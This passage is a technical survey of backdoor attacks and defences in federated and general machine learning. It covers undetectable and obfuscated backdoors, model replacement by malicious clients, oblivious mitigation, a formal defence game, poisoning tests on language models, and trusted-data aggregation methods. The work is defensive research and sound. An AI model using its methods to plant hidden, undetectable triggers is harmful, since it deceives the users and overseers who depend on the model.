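Choudhary and colleagues' attack is closer to what a client might do, because it modifies an ordinary trained network. The client would still have to get particular weights through the aggregation rule, which it can do by model replacement if the server uses plain averaging. Someone who downloads only the final model is then in the same position as the theorem's tester.

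The server can inspect more than the finished model. It can compare the new global model with the previous one, and without secure aggregation it can also read each update. An honest update reflects a client's data and doesn't look like the random noise in the theorem's reference model. A proof that a backdoor is undetectable in the finished model therefore doesn't show that the update that inserted it would also be undetectable.

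Goldwasser and colleagues think white-box undetectability is unlikely when clients can only poison their data, because poisoned data tend to leave statistical traces in a model. None of these papers proves that a client whose update is aggregated with others can plant an undetectable backdoor, whether by poisoning its data or by choosing its update. A server might therefore be able to detect every backdoor its clients can plant when the attacker fraction is small.

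Malicious clients gain more control over the model as their fraction rises. If all clients are malicious and send the same update, the average, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return that update. The clients can then set every weight that training can change, although a limit on update size may force them to take several rounds. A guarantee for every attacker fraction has to cover this case. Therefore, if sparse PCA is hard, a certificate for large pre-trained classifiers based only on inspecting the weights must either miss some backdoors or reject clean models with a little added noise.

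The attacker could also be the supplier of the initial model. Some federated projects start from a model that another organisation trained, as the instruction-tuning experiments with Llama 2 and Vicuna did. That organisation has all the control that these theorems require, so it could insert a backdoor before the first round, even if every client is honest. Comparing the final model with one from a run in which every client is honest wouldn't reveal the backdoor, since both runs would start from the same backdoored weights.

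## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

In some cases, a backdoor can provably be removed without being found. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes procedures that take any sufficiently accurate model, even one an attacker built, and return a model or a prediction over which the attacker has almost no influence. The procedures never look for a backdoor, so it doesn't matter if the backdoor is undetectable, like those of Bogdanov and colleagues. The proofs cover only data far simpler than photographs or text.

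### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Someone who wants 27 + 45 can avoid asking for it directly.

1. Pick a random number, say 60.
2. Ask the program for 27 + 60, which is 87, and for 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100.
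3. Ask it for 87 + 85, which is 72, the right answer.

Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so all three succeed more than half the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. If the program is wrong about 27 + 45 itself, the procedure corrects the mistake without anyone noticing it.

This works because the errors are scattered. An attacker could instead make the program wrong on every sum that includes 27, and the first call would always fail. A defence against backdoors therefore has to use queries that look like random draws from the whole population, whichever input the attacker targets.

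Randomized smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, doesn't remove undetected backdoors. It combines the model's answers on inputs close to a given input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the answers on all of those inputs with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy.

### What secure mitigation means

A mitigator is a procedure that turns a suspect model into a clean model, or into clean predictions, without first looking for a backdoor. Many different models are accurate on a given population $D$ of labelled examples, and an attacker picks one of them for its own purposes. A mitigator is secure if it cancels the effect of that choice.

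The definition compares the mitigator's output with a reference distribution over clean models, $G_D^{\text{ideal}}$. This may depend on the population but not on the supplied model. It could be the distribution of models that an honest training run would produce. Let $L_D(f)$ be the error rate of the supplied model $f$, and let $G_f$ be the distribution of what the mitigator returns when it receives $f$. For every $f$ with $L_D(f) \le \varepsilon_0$, the mitigator must satisfy

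$$\mathrm{TV}\big(G_f,\,G_D^{\text{ideal}}\big)\le\mu(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{g\sim G_f}\big[L_D(g)\le\varepsilon_1\big]\ge 1-\mu(s).$$

TV is the total variation distance. The defender can raise the security parameter $s$ by doing more work, and $\mu(s)$ shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/s$.

Suppose a model from the reference distribution has a 2% chance of misreading one particular stop sign with a sticker on it, and $\mu(s)$ is 0.001. The mitigated model then has at most a 2.1% chance of misreading it, even if the sticker was the attacker's trigger. This bound is almost exactly what a certificate of removal should provide, but mitigated models will still tend to misread any sign that reference models tend to misread.

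Goldwasser and colleagues require a mitigator to be more efficient than learning from scratch, which rules out simply training a new model on clean data. A global mitigator returns a whole model, while a local mitigator can save work by taking one input and returning only the label that a clean model would give it.

For local mitigators that predict numbers, the paper uses a weaker standard. The prediction for every input must be within $\delta$ of a reference function, except with negligible probability. The attacker may still control the result within that margin, but rounding with a random offset removes most of this control. If the defender rounds to multiples of $10\delta$, the total variation distance between the rounded prediction and the rounded reference value is at most about 0.1, though rounding can add an error of up to $10\delta$.

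All of this requires that the supplied model be accurate and that the population belong to a family for which a mitigator exists. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a modest number of clean examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second condition the only security assumption, because in general the defender can't verify it and has to rely on prior knowledge of the data.

### Rebuilding a model from its largest terms

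The global mitigator works on inputs made of $n$ bits, each written as +1 or −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of bits:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

The weight $\hat f(S)$ is called a Fourier coefficient, and it measures how closely the function follows the product of the bits in $S$. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold $\tau$ if each coefficient is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. The majority of three bits is an example:

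$$\mathrm{maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3 .$$

If the first two bits are +1 and the third is −1, the sum is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should be. All four non-zero coefficients have size 1/2, so $\tau$ is 1/2, even if the input contains many other bits that the function ignores.

Suppose an attacker supplies a model with 20 input bits. It returns the majority of the first three, but reverses its answer whenever ten of the other bits match a secret pattern. Only 1 input in 1,024 matches, so the model is 99.9% accurate. Reversing an answer changes it by 2, so each coefficient shifts by at most 2/1,024, or about 0.002. In size, the four large coefficients remain at least 0.498, and the others are at most 0.002. The mitigator proceeds as follows.

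1. It runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a method from 1989 that finds the products with large coefficients by querying the function on chosen inputs, without trying every product. For $\tau = 1/2$, the resulting list includes every product whose coefficient is at least 1/3 in size and none whose coefficient is below 1/4. Here that means exactly the four products in the majority function.
2. It sets the suspect model aside and estimates the four coefficients again from clean labelled examples, by averaging the label times the product.
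3. It returns a model that adds up the four terms and takes the sign.

With 300 clean examples, the chance that any of the four estimates is off by 0.25 or more is below 0.1%. If all four errors are smaller than that, they add up to less than 1 and can't change the sign, so the new model computes the majority correctly on all of the roughly one million possible inputs, including those with the trigger.

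The attacker can influence the result only through the list of products, and every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list. In the general proof, the supplied model and the heavy function $h$ are both close to the true labels, so they are close to each other, and no coefficient differs by more than $\tau/3$. Coefficients that are at least $\tau$ in $h$ are therefore at least $2\tau/3$ in the supplied model, and those that are zero in $h$ are at most $\tau/3$. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires that $h$ and the supplied model each have an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. In the example this limit is 1/576, and the backdoored model's error rate is 1/1,024, which is below it.

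The method saves the most work on functions such as decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$. With 1,024 input bits, such a tree checks at most ten bits of any input. The standard way to learn it from random examples is to estimate a coefficient for every group of up to ten bits, and there are more than $10^{23}$ groups. Researchers conjecture that no method can learn such functions from random examples in polynomial time, even when they depend on only $\log_2 n$ of the bits. The mitigator can learn them in polynomial time because it can query the supplied model.

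But the theorem's conditions become severe for these trees. Because $\tau$ is only 1/512, the model must be wrong on fewer than 1 in 37 million inputs. A more direct calculation for yes-or-no labels gives a looser limit. If the model and $h$ each have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, they disagree on at most $2\varepsilon_0$ of inputs, and no coefficient differs by more than $4\varepsilon_0$. An error rate of $\tau/12$, or about 1 in 6,100, would therefore be low enough. The theorem's bound on the number of clean examples also grows with $1/\tau^2$. For a final error rate of 1%, it is on the order of 26 million before constant factors. In this case the mitigator saves computing time but may need a great deal of clean data.

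Mitigation also removes true exceptions along with backdoors. Suppose the correct label is reversed for inputs that contain the ten-bit pattern. The labels are still within 1/1,024 of the majority function, so the theorem applies. The mitigator then returns the plain majority function, which is wrong on all of those inputs, even if the original model had learned the exception. Mitigation therefore doesn't solve the two-worlds problem for rare inputs, because choosing the reference distribution already means choosing the simpler function.

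### Predicting from two points on a line

The local mitigators apply to models that predict numbers. In the simplest case, the inputs are points spread uniformly over a convex region in $n$ dimensions, and the labels are close to a linear function of the inputs. The attacker has chosen an input $x^*$ and corrupted the model at that point and perhaps everywhere near it.

The addition trick would split $x^*$ into a random point $u$ and the remainder $x^*-u$. This fails because the remainder depends on $x^*$, so it may land where the attacker has corrupted the model or outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues use a line instead.

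1. Draw a point $x$ uniformly from the region. Let $r$ be its distance from $x^*$.
2. Extend the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the region, and let $t$ be its length. Choose a second point $x'$ on this line, at a distance $r'$ from $x^*$ drawn with density $n\,r'^{\,n-1}/t^n$.
3. Query the model $f$ at both points and follow the straight line through the two values back to $x^*$, which gives the estimate

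$$\frac{r\,f(x')-r'f(x)}{r-r'} .$$

4. Repeat many times, discard pairs that are too close together, and take the median of the estimates.

The density in the second step makes $x'$ uniform over the whole region too. Choosing $x'$ uniformly along the line would pick points near $x^*$ too often. Each query on its own therefore has the same distribution as a random input, and an accurate model is nearly always right on such inputs.

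Suppose the two distances are 0.9 and 0.8 and the correct values there are 2.9 and 2.8. The estimate is (0.9 × 2.8 − 0.8 × 2.9)/0.1 = 2. If the first value is 0.01 too high and the second 0.01 too low, the estimate falls to 1.83. Its error is 17 times the error in each value because the points are much closer to each other than to $x^*$.

This is normal in high dimensions, since nearly all of a region's volume lies near its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the points are in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. If $x^*$ is at the centre, both queries usually land there, and the error grows by a factor of order $n$. The theorem therefore requires the model to be within $\delta/20n$ of the label on at least 99% of inputs, and the labels to be equally close to a linear function. The mitigator's prediction is then within $\delta$ of the linear function at every $x^*$, except with probability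 $4e^{-s}$. The mitigator uses at most $640s$ queries and no clean examples. For $s = 10$, it uses at most 6,400 queries per prediction and fails with probability below 0.02%. For inputs with 784 numbers and $\delta = 0.1$, the supplied model would have to be accurate to about 0.000006.

Clean examples reduce this growth if the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. The defender compares the model's predictions with clean labels at random points, estimates the systematic error an attacker built in, and subtracts it. Predictions are then correct on average for every $x^*$, though an attacker can still make them more variable. For large $n$, the error grows by a factor of $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, and the method uses about $\sqrt n\,\ln n$ clean examples.

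If the labels follow a polynomial of degree $d$, the mitigator queries $d+1$ points on the line and fits a curve through them. The error can now grow by a factor of $4(80nd^2)^d$, which is about 250 billion for 784 inputs and degree 2.

Some of that growth is unavoidable. On a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, the zero function and $1-\|x\|^2$ differ by 1 at the centre, but the second function is below 0.036 at all but about one in a million points. A model that always outputs zero is therefore accurate to within 0.036 at nearly every point, whichever function is the true one, and its outputs can't be used to determine the right value at the centre. Goldwasser and colleagues use this example to show that, if a mitigator has to approximate the true function, the error must grow at least as fast as $n^{d/4}$.

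### When queries are no better than examples

A mitigator can do better than learning from scratch because it can query the supplied model on any input, whereas a learner can't choose its examples. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman shows that this advantage disappears if the method has to work for every data distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the theorem as follows.

1. Suppose a fast mitigator works for every distribution. It must also work when the supplied model is honest and always right, so it is a fast way to learn from queries to the correct labels.
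2. A learner without such a model can collect a large random sample and pretend that it is the whole population. It has the label of every example in the sample, so it can answer the mitigator's queries itself.
3. If the sample is large enough, a model that is accurate on the sample is also accurate on the real population. The learner therefore gets an equally good result from random examples alone, in about the same time.

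The required sample size depends on the VC dimension of the function class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can split three suitably placed points in every possible way but can't do this for any set of four.

The argument doesn't apply when the distribution is fixed in advance. A sample treated as a whole population is very far from uniform over all inputs, so a method that works only for uniform inputs gives no guarantee on the sample. This is one reason the mitigators above assume uniform inputs.

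Even uniform inputs don't help if the labels have no structure. Suppose a coin flip decides the label of each of the $2^n$ possible inputs. A query or a random example then reveals one label and nothing about the others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner can replace any mitigator by using about twice as many random examples as the mitigator uses examples and queries.

Both limits concern black-box access. A federated server also has the weights, and reading them could in principle help.

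### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who can read the whole model. It defines defence as a game over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions with yes-or-no outputs.

1. The attacker chooses a data distribution and a clean function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
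3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender judges one input at a time, as a local mitigator does. Because the function has only two possible outputs, a defender who recognises a triggered input also learns the clean function's output for it.

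The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the clean and backdoored functions. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing the functions could pick a clean function that returns 1 at the trigger and a backdoored function that returns 1 somewhere else. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns 1 at a random input, along with an input on which it returns 0, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

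For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence is therefore reliable only if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than one over the VC dimension. The winning strategy resembles the voting certificates, with samples from the suspect function in place of groups of clients. The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and repeats this many times. At least four-fifths of these training sets are likely to contain no altered input, so most of the new functions learn only clean behaviour. If most of them disagree with the suspect function on the input in question, the defender rejects it.

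If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, each training set has about 2,000 inputs. For a class with VC dimension 20, the proof bounds the chance of losing at about 3%. For a class with VC dimension 1,000, the bound is useless. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights. For the bound to be useful for a network with a million weights, the backdoor would have to affect far less than one input in a million.

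Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against in this game, but in the edge-case experiments rare inputs favoured the attacker. The results differ because the game draws its trigger at random from the same distribution as every other input, so ordinary examples usually determine the trigger's correct label. They may not determine the correct label for inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately, such as planes in one airline's livery.

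### Obfuscated circuits and shallow trees

A defender with limited computing power can still protect any efficiently learnable class of functions by using an efficient learner in the same voting strategy. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions as the obfuscation result of Kalavasis and colleagues, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes practically any program of reasonable size. This holds even if the backdoor changes the output on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

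In the proof, the clean function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. To insert the backdoor, the attacker makes a version of the key that works everywhere except at the trigger, writes the wrong output for the trigger into the code, and obfuscates the result. The defender has all of the code and the triggered input, but can't tell whether the output there is right. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, because $\varepsilon$ is far below one over the VC dimension. So white-box access doesn't make defense possible in general either, though Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction.

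For decision trees with uniform inputs, by contrast, a defender who can read the model needs very little computation. An input that reaches an answer after $k$ questions shares that answer with a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches its answer after $k_1$ questions in the clean tree and $k_2$ in the backdoored one. The trees then disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(k_1+k_2)}$ of inputs. If they may disagree on at most $2^{-40}$, one of the two paths must have at least 20 questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input follows a path that long less than 0.1% of the time, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender only has to count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. This requires no examples and takes no longer than running the tree once.

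The two 2024 papers make almost opposite choices about what the attacker controls.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Fixed by nature, within a known family | Chosen by the attacker |
| Input to protect | Chosen by the attacker | Drawn at random |
| True labels | May be noisy | Match a function in the class exactly |
| Access to the model | Answers only | Full description |
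| Clean labelled examples | Used by some mitigators | None |
| Goal | A prediction close to a clean reference | Recognising a triggered input |

On the first two rows, the model of Goldwasser and colleagues fits federated learning better, because a malicious client normally picks its own trigger but can't change what road signs look like. The game's assumption of full access is more realistic.

### Poisoned labels and smooth boundaries

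In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison training labels can't create a backdoor as hard to analyse as the obfuscated one. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can recover the same rule by repeating the training. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

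Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. For federated learning, this suggests that data poisoning alone can't reproduce the worst case for circuits, but the theorem doesn't cover a client who chooses its update directly. The defender's reconstruction also requires examples of triggered inputs, which a mitigator doesn't need. Kaneko notes that in practice these examples come from deliberate attack tests or from analysis after an incident.

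Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, point out that mitigation theory assumes a well-behaved classifier, and ask how to train one. A classifier is well-behaved if few inputs lie within a short distance of a point where its answer changes. For Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, they give an algorithm that finds such a classifier with nearly the best possible accuracy. Its running time is $d$ raised to a power that grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of accuracy. For a loss of 10 percentage points, that power is on the order of 100, so the result is purely theoretical for now.

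They also describe a recent approach called testable sanitization, which needs no assumption about the data distribution. The procedure takes a supposedly well-behaved classifier and samples from the population, and must either reject the classifier or return a similar one that withstands small changes to almost all inputs. The distance at which this protection holds shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, or 28 for images of 784 pixels. Lange and colleagues call this approach exciting, and it drops the assumption that most limits the mitigators of 2024. But it protects against small changes to an input, not against wrong answers on natural inputs. A model that mislabels every plane of one airline could have a smooth decision boundary around those planes, and the sanitized version could still mislabel them.

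### If every client were malicious

Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind a tax office that buys a fraud detector from an outside company, so applying their theorems to federated learning is an inference. Their guarantee covers every accurate model, regardless of who produced it, so it would hold for an accurate global model at any attacker fraction, even if every client were malicious. It would also cover a backdoor in the initial model, because the reference distribution depends on the population and not on any training run. Their mitigators are compatible with secure aggregation because they only query the finished model.

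In one narrow case, this satisfies every condition for certified removal. Suppose clients train a model to predict a number from a million features, and the true labels are almost exactly linear. The server has 1,000 clean examples, which are far too few to fit a million weights but enough to check the global model. If more than 1% of the model's predictions were outside the required tolerance, it would have less than a 0.005% chance of passing all 1,000 checks. Once the model passes, the basic linear mitigator protects every prediction, whatever the clients did.

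The tolerance in this case is one twenty-millionth of the error that the server is willing to accept, and the features must be uniform over a convex region. Few real models or datasets come close to meeting these conditions. The checks also have to use the server's own examples, because malicious clients could report any accuracy they liked. If the clients send useless updates instead of a backdoor, the model fails the check and the server has no usable model, since mitigation doesn't protect against sabotage.

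Image classifiers are even further from meeting the Fourier theorem's conditions. A function with answers +1 and −1 has no coefficient larger than 1, so the theorem requires an error rate of at most 1/144, or about 0.7%. The undefended CIFAR-10 models in *Hammer and Anvil* were wrong on at least 15% of test images. Even the looser limit of $\tau/12$ would allow at most about 8%, and nothing suggests that the labels of photographs are close to a Fourier-heavy function of their pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence, and leave open whether the same kind of proof would work for any broader family that is common in real data.

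## Can a small trusted dataset replace the honest majority?

With a small trusted dataset, meaning clean examples that the attacker can't alter, a server can often train a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs even if most clients are malicious. But those examples don't rule out a backdoor on inputs unlike any of them.

Trusted data are easier to obtain than the simple, well-understood populations that secure mitigation requires. *FLTrust* gives the example of Google, which had its employees type on its phone keyboard to create a clean dataset for next-word prediction.

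A trusted dataset helps because it doesn't come from the clients. In the two-worlds argument, nothing the clients send can show which half of them is honest, but one trusted photo of the road sign would. The dataset can help even when it is far too small to train a good model alone. In a test on handwritten digits, a model trained only on 100 trusted examples had an error rate of 21%. When FLTrust used 100 trusted examples to evaluate the updates of 100 clients, the error rate was 5%.

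### Scoring updates against the server's own

In FLTrust, the server trains on its trusted dataset in every round, as a client would, to obtain its own update $g_0$. It then processes the clients' updates $g_i$.

1. The server computes the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The client's trust score $T_i$ is the cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
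2. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i .$$

Suppose the model has two weights and the server's own update is (2, 0). Client A sends (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the server's update, and the server rescales it to length 2, giving (1.2, 1.6). Client B sends (80, −60), which has a cosine of 0.8 and is rescaled to (1.6, −1.2), so its length gives it no advantage. Client C sends (−30, 40), which the server ignores because its cosine is negative. The average, weighted by cosine, is about (1.43, 0).

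A low trust score reduces a malicious client's weight only relative to honest clients with higher scores. Suppose 10 honest clients each score 0.5 and 90 malicious clients each score 0.1. The totals are 5 and 9, so the malicious clients have 64% of the weight. If every client is malicious and all of them send the same update, their scores cancel out of the formula, however low they are, and the server adopts that update, scaled to the length of $g_0$.

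Cao and Lai (2019), in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use a stricter test. Their server accepts an update only if

$$\|g_i-g_0\|\le \xi\,\|g_0\| ,$$

and then averages the accepted updates with its own. In their main experiment $\xi$ was about 0.27, which excludes any update more than about 15 degrees away from the server's. A smaller $\xi$ leaves attackers less room but rejects more honest clients.

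*ByGARS* gives each client a reputation score that can be negative. If a client always sends its true gradient multiplied by −2, the server learns to give it a negative score, which reverses the update and makes it useful. In principle, this works even if every client attacks this way.

In all three methods the server has to read individual updates, so none of them works with ordinary secure aggregation.

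### What the convergence theorems prove

Each of these methods has a theorem that covers any number of malicious clients. The theorems concern how close training gets to the best possible model $w^*$, and they assume a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss instead has many low points.

The theorem for ByGARS also assumes that every malicious client multiplies its honest gradient by a random number drawn from a fixed distribution. An update that plants a backdoor isn't a multiple of an honest gradient, so the proof doesn't cover backdoors.

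FLTrust's theorem and that of Cao and Lai allow arbitrary updates. In both, the error that remains after many rounds is proportional to a quantity of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $N$ the number of trusted examples and $\sigma$ a measure of how much gradients vary between examples. With a million weights and 100 trusted examples, the square root is 100. Training on the trusted examples alone gives an error of the same order, so these theorems don't show that the clients contribute anything. Cao and Lai say openly that their bound is no tighter than the one for trusted data alone. It has to hold even when all the clients are malicious and their updates pass the test. In fact the bound is smallest when $\xi$ is zero and the server ignores practically everyone.

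The conditions for convergence are also hard to meet. Even with perfect trusted data, Cao and Lai's bound guarantees convergence only if $\xi$ is below $\mu/(2L)$, where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The limit depends on this ratio because an error that is small compared with the whole gradient can still overwhelm progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In their experiment on artificial data, the largest curvature was 100 times the smallest, so $\xi$ would have had to be below 0.005. Their formula for setting $\xi$ would then require about 8 billion trusted examples.

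FLTrust's theorem has a more serious problem. Its proof allows the combined update to miss the true gradient by up to twice that gradient's length, which is enough to reverse it. With perfect trusted data and learning rate $\alpha$, the theorem states that the distance to $w^*$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho$ per round, where

$$\rho = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}-2\alpha L .$$

The square root is the standard shrinkage factor for gradient descent at a learning rate of $\mu/2L^2$. At that rate the last term equals $\mu/L$, which makes $\rho$ negative for every strongly convex loss. The bound then grows each round, so it gives no guarantee.

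The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. When Cao and Lai made 60 of 100 workers reverse their gradients, their method reached a given loss in 140 rounds, while training on the trusted data alone took 300. Their method also beat training on the trusted data alone when 90 workers were malicious. But the attackers in these tests sent reversed or random gradients, and none tried to plant a backdoor.

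FLTrust's tests included a backdoor attack. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was at most 3% on all six datasets, compared with 100% on four of them under plain averaging. On one version of the digits data, it stayed near zero with up to 95% of clients malicious. The attack relied on multiplying its updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels any such factor. The researchers also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust, but it aimed to ruin the model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. FLTrust withstood it with roughly 40 to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. They didn't report a backdoor attack designed specifically against FLTrust.

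### Inputs that the trusted data lack

If training ended exactly at $w^*$, there would be no backdoor, because $w^*$ is the best model for clean data. Ending close enough to $w^*$ would also prevent a backdoor. Suppose a linear classifier outputs "yes" when its score $w\cdot x$ is positive, and a theorem guarantees that the trained weights are within $r$ of $w^*$. The attacker can then change the score of an input $x$ by at most $r\,\|x\|$. If the score $w^*$ gives a triggered input is further from zero than that, the attacker can't change the answer.

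This would be a valid certificate at every attacker fraction. But in the theorems above, $r$ is about as large as for a model trained on the trusted data alone. If the dataset were large enough to make $r$ useful, the server could train its own model on it and discard the federated one.

For a neural network, convergence is even weaker evidence. Many different networks fit ordinary data equally well, and some of them contain backdoors. Comparing updates with a trusted one helps only if training on the trusted examples would weaken the backdoor, and those examples may be unrelated to it. Suppose the attacker targets a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000. A random set of 100 trusted examples has a 1% chance of including one, and a set of 2,000 has an 18% chance. For a 95% chance, the server would need about 30,000 examples, more than half of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the trigger is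 an artificial pattern, ordinary examples won't contain it, however many the server has.

FLTrust tested a milder version of this problem by over-representing one class in the trusted dataset. On CIFAR-10, under its strongest attack on accuracy, the error rate was 20% with a balanced dataset and 68% when one class made up 60% of it. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing even without an attack. The attack success rate stayed low in these runs, but at 80% that isn't evidence that the defense worked, because a model that guesses has no working backdoor.

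A server can learn more from each trusted example by checking the inputs around it. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) check whether any change to an image's pixels below a set size would alter the model's answer, using a method that can't miss any case. They designed this for rounds in which attackers happen to outnumber honest clients. In their simulation, 35% of 500 clients were malicious, but only five clients took part in each round, so malicious clients would be the majority in nearly a quarter of rounds. An honest majority overall therefore isn't enough for a rule like the median.

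In one experiment, clients trained models to resist small pixel changes. On handwritten digits, the backdoored model was as accurate as the honest one on ordinary images and scored slightly better in a standard test of resistance. But an exhaustive check confirmed 91% of the honest model's answers and none of the backdoored model's. On CIFAR-10, it confirmed 60% for the honest model and 41% for the backdoored one.

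An attacker who knew which images the server would check could make a digit model pass on those images and remain weak on others. This worked for a weakness without a trigger, but when Zizzo and colleagues tried it with a backdoor, the extra training destroyed the backdoor. The check takes seconds per image for complex data, so they used only 100 images for CIFAR-10. It also covers only small pixel changes to trusted examples, which excludes a natural image of an unfamiliar aeroplane.

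### Choosing from a short list of models

When most of the data are malicious, the server can't identify the right answer, but it may be able to narrow the possibilities down to a few. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study two ways of doing this, under the assumption that a known share $\alpha$ of the data is honest:

- In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate.
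- In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives a few trusted examples and has to return a single answer.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 clients are honest, and the other 700 form two groups of 350 that each imitate honest clients from a different population. The server finds three plausible groups and returns a model for each. Attackers can't make this list much longer, because a wrong model is plausible only if about as many clients support it as support the correct one. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is honest, the list can contain at most about $1/\alpha$ clearly different models.

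Trusted examples can then be used to choose among the candidates. Charikar and colleagues point out that about $\log m$ examples are enough for $m$ candidates, since each example tends to eliminate much of the list. Their results cover estimating an average and minimising a convex loss. For an average, the error is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma$ bounds the spread of honest data in any direction. The error grows as the honest fraction $\alpha$ shrinks, but not with the number of dimensions.

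Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, apply semi-verified learning to distributed training without producing a list. The server repeatedly removes updates that lie far out in the directions where clients disagree most. Eventually strong disagreement remains in only a few directions. The server uses its trusted data for those and the clients' average for all the others:

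$$\hat\mu = P\,\mu(A)+(I-P)\,\mu(S) .$$

Here $\mu(A)$ is the average gradient on the trusted data, $\mu(S)$ is the average of the remaining updates, and $P$ keeps only the directions of disagreement. There must be more than $8/\alpha$ of these directions. With 30% of clients honest ($\alpha = 0.3$), the trusted data are needed only to estimate the gradient along 27 directions instead of a million, so a small dataset can be enough.

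The resulting bound doesn't grow with the number of weights, provided the number of clients grows in proportion. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that the bound is poor for models with many more weights than there are clients. Their own test on handwritten digits is such a case, with about 25,000 weights and 500 clients. With 350 malicious clients and 50 trusted examples, the method still did clearly better in that test than FLTrust's predecessors, including Cao and Lai's method.

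The proof also requires that the attacker know nothing about the trusted examples. Otherwise the attacker could submit false updates that mirror the honest ones around the trusted average, and the server couldn't use the trusted data to tell which were honest. The trusted examples may be hard to keep secret over many rounds, because they influence every model the server sends out.

Longer lists can be more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that for bell-shaped data with the same known spread in every direction, the list needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ has a size of about

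$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

up to a constant in the exponent. If a quarter of the data is honest and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, this is about 2,200 candidates when the constant is 1. Roughly 30 trusted points could choose among them in any number of dimensions, while trusted data alone would take about 4 million points in a million dimensions. An error of 0.1 would take a list of more than $10^{80}$ candidates. The algorithm also needs a number of untrusted points that grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for now this is a result about what is possible in theory.

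These methods would protect against backdoors only if the trusted data could distinguish a clean candidate from a backdoored one. A few examples are enough to choose between averages that are far apart. But two models that disagree on one input in 10,000 give the same outputs on most sets of 2,000 examples, so choosing between them with such a set is usually no better than guessing.

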